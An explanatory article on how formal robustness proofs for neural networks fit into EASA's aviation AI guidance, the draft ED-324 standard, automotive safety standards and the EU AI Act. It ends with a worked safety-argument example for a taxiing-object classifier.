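EASA's stability objective (LM-12) requires applicants to verify the trained network over its whole ODD, including rare and extreme cases. EASA discusses formal methods under the next objective, on adverse conditions (LM-13), where it calls them "promising" but apparently "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests running solvers to find adversarial inputs and adding those inputs to the training data. The solvers' useful output is then the counterexamples, and Airbus similarly used its analysis of the taxiing classifier to guide further development.

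EASA's strongest wording concerns the conversion of a trained network into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Objective IMP-06 requires engineers to show that the conversion has not harmed the network's properties, and EASA expects that "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" will be necessary for this. Further objectives require engineers to verify stability and robustness again on the converted network. A certificate for the original network is therefore not enough on its own, which is sensible because rounding and the order of additions can make the two versions produce different outputs. EASA adds that graphics processors will need guidance of their own.

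EASA had already tried formal methods with Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA project, which ended in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners showed that these methods can help assess a neural network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They tested a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance crews on the ground. They recommended no particular tool and concluded that the methods need further work before they can handle networks with many inputs.

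The bearing estimator is weak support for certificates in vision. Its inputs presumably have a physical meaning, so an engineer could write a rule such as "more vibration never lengthens the predicted life" and try to prove it for all valid inputs. A single pixel value has no such meaning. ISO/IEC likewise note that global properties are easier to specify for collision-avoidance systems, whose inputs have meanings, than for networks whose individual inputs have none. A maintenance crew also has time to notice a bad estimate, while a flight crew on final approach may not.

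A follow-up research project, MLEAP, did include images. EASA lists the project's three use cases as transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting equipment with a camera during maintenance. None of them involves a camera that guides an aircraft. EASA (2024) said MLEAP's final report would support its rulemaking and the ED-324 committee.

### The aviation rules still in draft

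EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Applicants in late 2026 therefore have guidance but no final rule on how much weight a robustness proof carries.

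Much will depend on ED-324, because EASA's proposal refers to its draft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, an August 2025 presentation, the committee limits the standard's first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The first issue also excludes functions above development assurance level C. These levels run from A, the most demanding, to E, based on how severe a failure would be.

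On a large passenger aircraft, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A, so the standard's first issue could not cover it. In many small aircraft the same failure may require only level C, as EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains in its account of another working group. The standard could therefore cover a network that helps with landing on a light aircraft but not on an airliner.

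The committee calls its approach "performance-based" and treats machine-learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. That favours measured error rates over proofs about single images, although an applicant might still use a proof to support a requirement about sensor noise. The first issue does not cover information security, so a certificate offered as protection against attackers would have no obvious place in it. A subgroup formed in 2025 is working on security.

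EUROCAE once gave 31 December 2025 as the target publication date. The target moved to June 2026 in the August presentation, after a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and then to the third quarter of 2026 in the annual report. Publication was still unconfirmed in early October.

### Road vehicles and the AI Act

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", such as when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified.

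A certificate can help with a known hazardous scenario. If noise in a particular camera is a possible trigger, a proof can show that the noise does not change the label in the scenes tested. Certificates cannot replace the search for unknown hazardous scenarios through driving, simulation and monitoring, because a proof starts from an image that engineers already have.

ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI components. Manufacturers derive the component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then support them with an argument based on data, design, testing and monitoring in service. They may need to specify robustness as one of the component's properties. The document lets them choose the method, so they could use a proof where it addresses a specific requirement.

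Aviation and automotive standards could take their method from an ISO/IEC standard that deals directly with proofs. Under that standard, a proof can answer a closed question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the stable domain is. With a pixel norm, the answer to the open question is the certified radius. The standard's example of a local property is that an image correctly labelled as a car keeps that label for every rotation within 5 degrees, which is a certificate for a named change rather than a pixel norm. ISO/IEC warn that such guarantees do not extend to other samples, and present formal methods as a complement to statistical testing.

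Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The attacks that providers should address where appropriate include inputs designed to make a model err. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system, so a carmaker could meet the requirement with a second sensor instead of a certificate.

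The article does not apply directly to most car and aircraft systems, because the Act leaves these products to their own safety laws. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, and neighbouring articles do the same for vehicle approval. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The details will therefore probably come from aviation and vehicle regulators.

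### Choosing the perturbation and adding other evidence

EASA asks applicants to test stability against "anticipated perturbations", such as sensor noise. The perturbation size should therefore be based on how the sensor behaves in service, and an applicant can't justify 8 grey levels just because researchers often use that size. ISO/IEC ask developers to describe the domain by attributes with stated limits. In one of their examples, a face-capture system requires faces that are at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically more than 70% visible.

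Such limits also help to cap the radius. If an ODD specifies the smallest and faintest pedestrian the network must detect, an engineer can work out how large the ball can be before it includes images in which that pedestrian has disappeared. None of the texts describes this calculation.

Most of the evidence that EASA requires concerns the rest of the ODD. Applicants must show that their test data represent the whole ODD, measure the network's performance on those data, and test it in adverse weather and on inputs from outside the ODD. They must also measure performance for every pair of ODD parameters. Ten parameters at five levels each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 cases, compared with 9.8 million combinations of all ten. These cases include low sun on a wet runway, but the tests might miss a combination of three parameters, such as low sun on a wet runway seen through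 a dirty lens.

EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. It acknowledges that theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. If applicants can only partly meet an objective, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk, which it calls residual risk, by other means.

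### One entry in a safety argument

An invented example shows how a certificate could be used within these limits. Suppose a taxiing aircraft carries a classifier like the Airbus prototype, with the same four labels and 32-by-32-pixel greyscale crops. The noise, calculated from the camera's data sheet, has a standard deviation of at most 0.004 per value after the software shrinks the crop. The difference between two frames of a motionless scene then has a standard deviation of at most 0.0057 per value, and seven times that is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that any of the 1,024 values differs by more than 0.04 is below two in a billion per frame.

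| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In at least 84% of taxiing scenes within the ODD, the network labels the object correctly and sensor noise does not change the label. |
| Evidence | Engineers tested 2,000 labelled crops, one per scene. The network labelled 1,900 correctly, and a sound verifier proved 1,710 of those at an L-infinity radius of 0.04, using the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer. |
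| Assumption about the perturbation set | Noise moves no value by more than 0.04, and no image within that distance has a different true label. |
| Remaining doubt | The proof covers neither the 290 other crops nor haze, glare, motion and objects outside the four classes. It also assumes that an earlier stage has found the object. |

The observed rate is 1,710 of 2,000 crops, or 85.5%, and 84% is the lower limit at 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the crops are independent and represent the scenes the aircraft will meet, so it depends on the quality of the data as well as on the proof. It applies to certified accuracy, and the claim that future images will fall inside balls around old ones would be much stronger.

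Testing could hardly replace the proof, because showing by sampling that noise causes fewer than two errors in a billion frames of one scene would take well over a billion noisy copies without a mistake. But the example is a favourable case for verification, since at a radius of 0.05 the Airbus researchers had proofs for only about a fifth of their correctly labelled crops.

Both parts of the assumption need their own evidence. Real sensors have stuck pixels, which the normal distribution leaves out. If the software averages 49 camera pixels into each value, one stuck pixel moves that value by at most about 0.02, or half the allowance, and two neighbouring stuck pixels could use all of it. The ODD also has to exclude people who differ from the tarmac by 0.04 or less, because the ball around an empty crop contains them. Another sensor or better lighting has to cover those cases.

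The entry supports part of EASA's stability objective but does almost nothing to support the adverse-conditions objective. The 100 mislabelled crops matter more for safety than the 190 correct ones without a proof, and a reviewer would want to know how many of the 100 showed a person labelled Negative. If the manufacturer later fits a camera with twice the noise, the radius becomes 0.08 and the engineers have to run every proof again.
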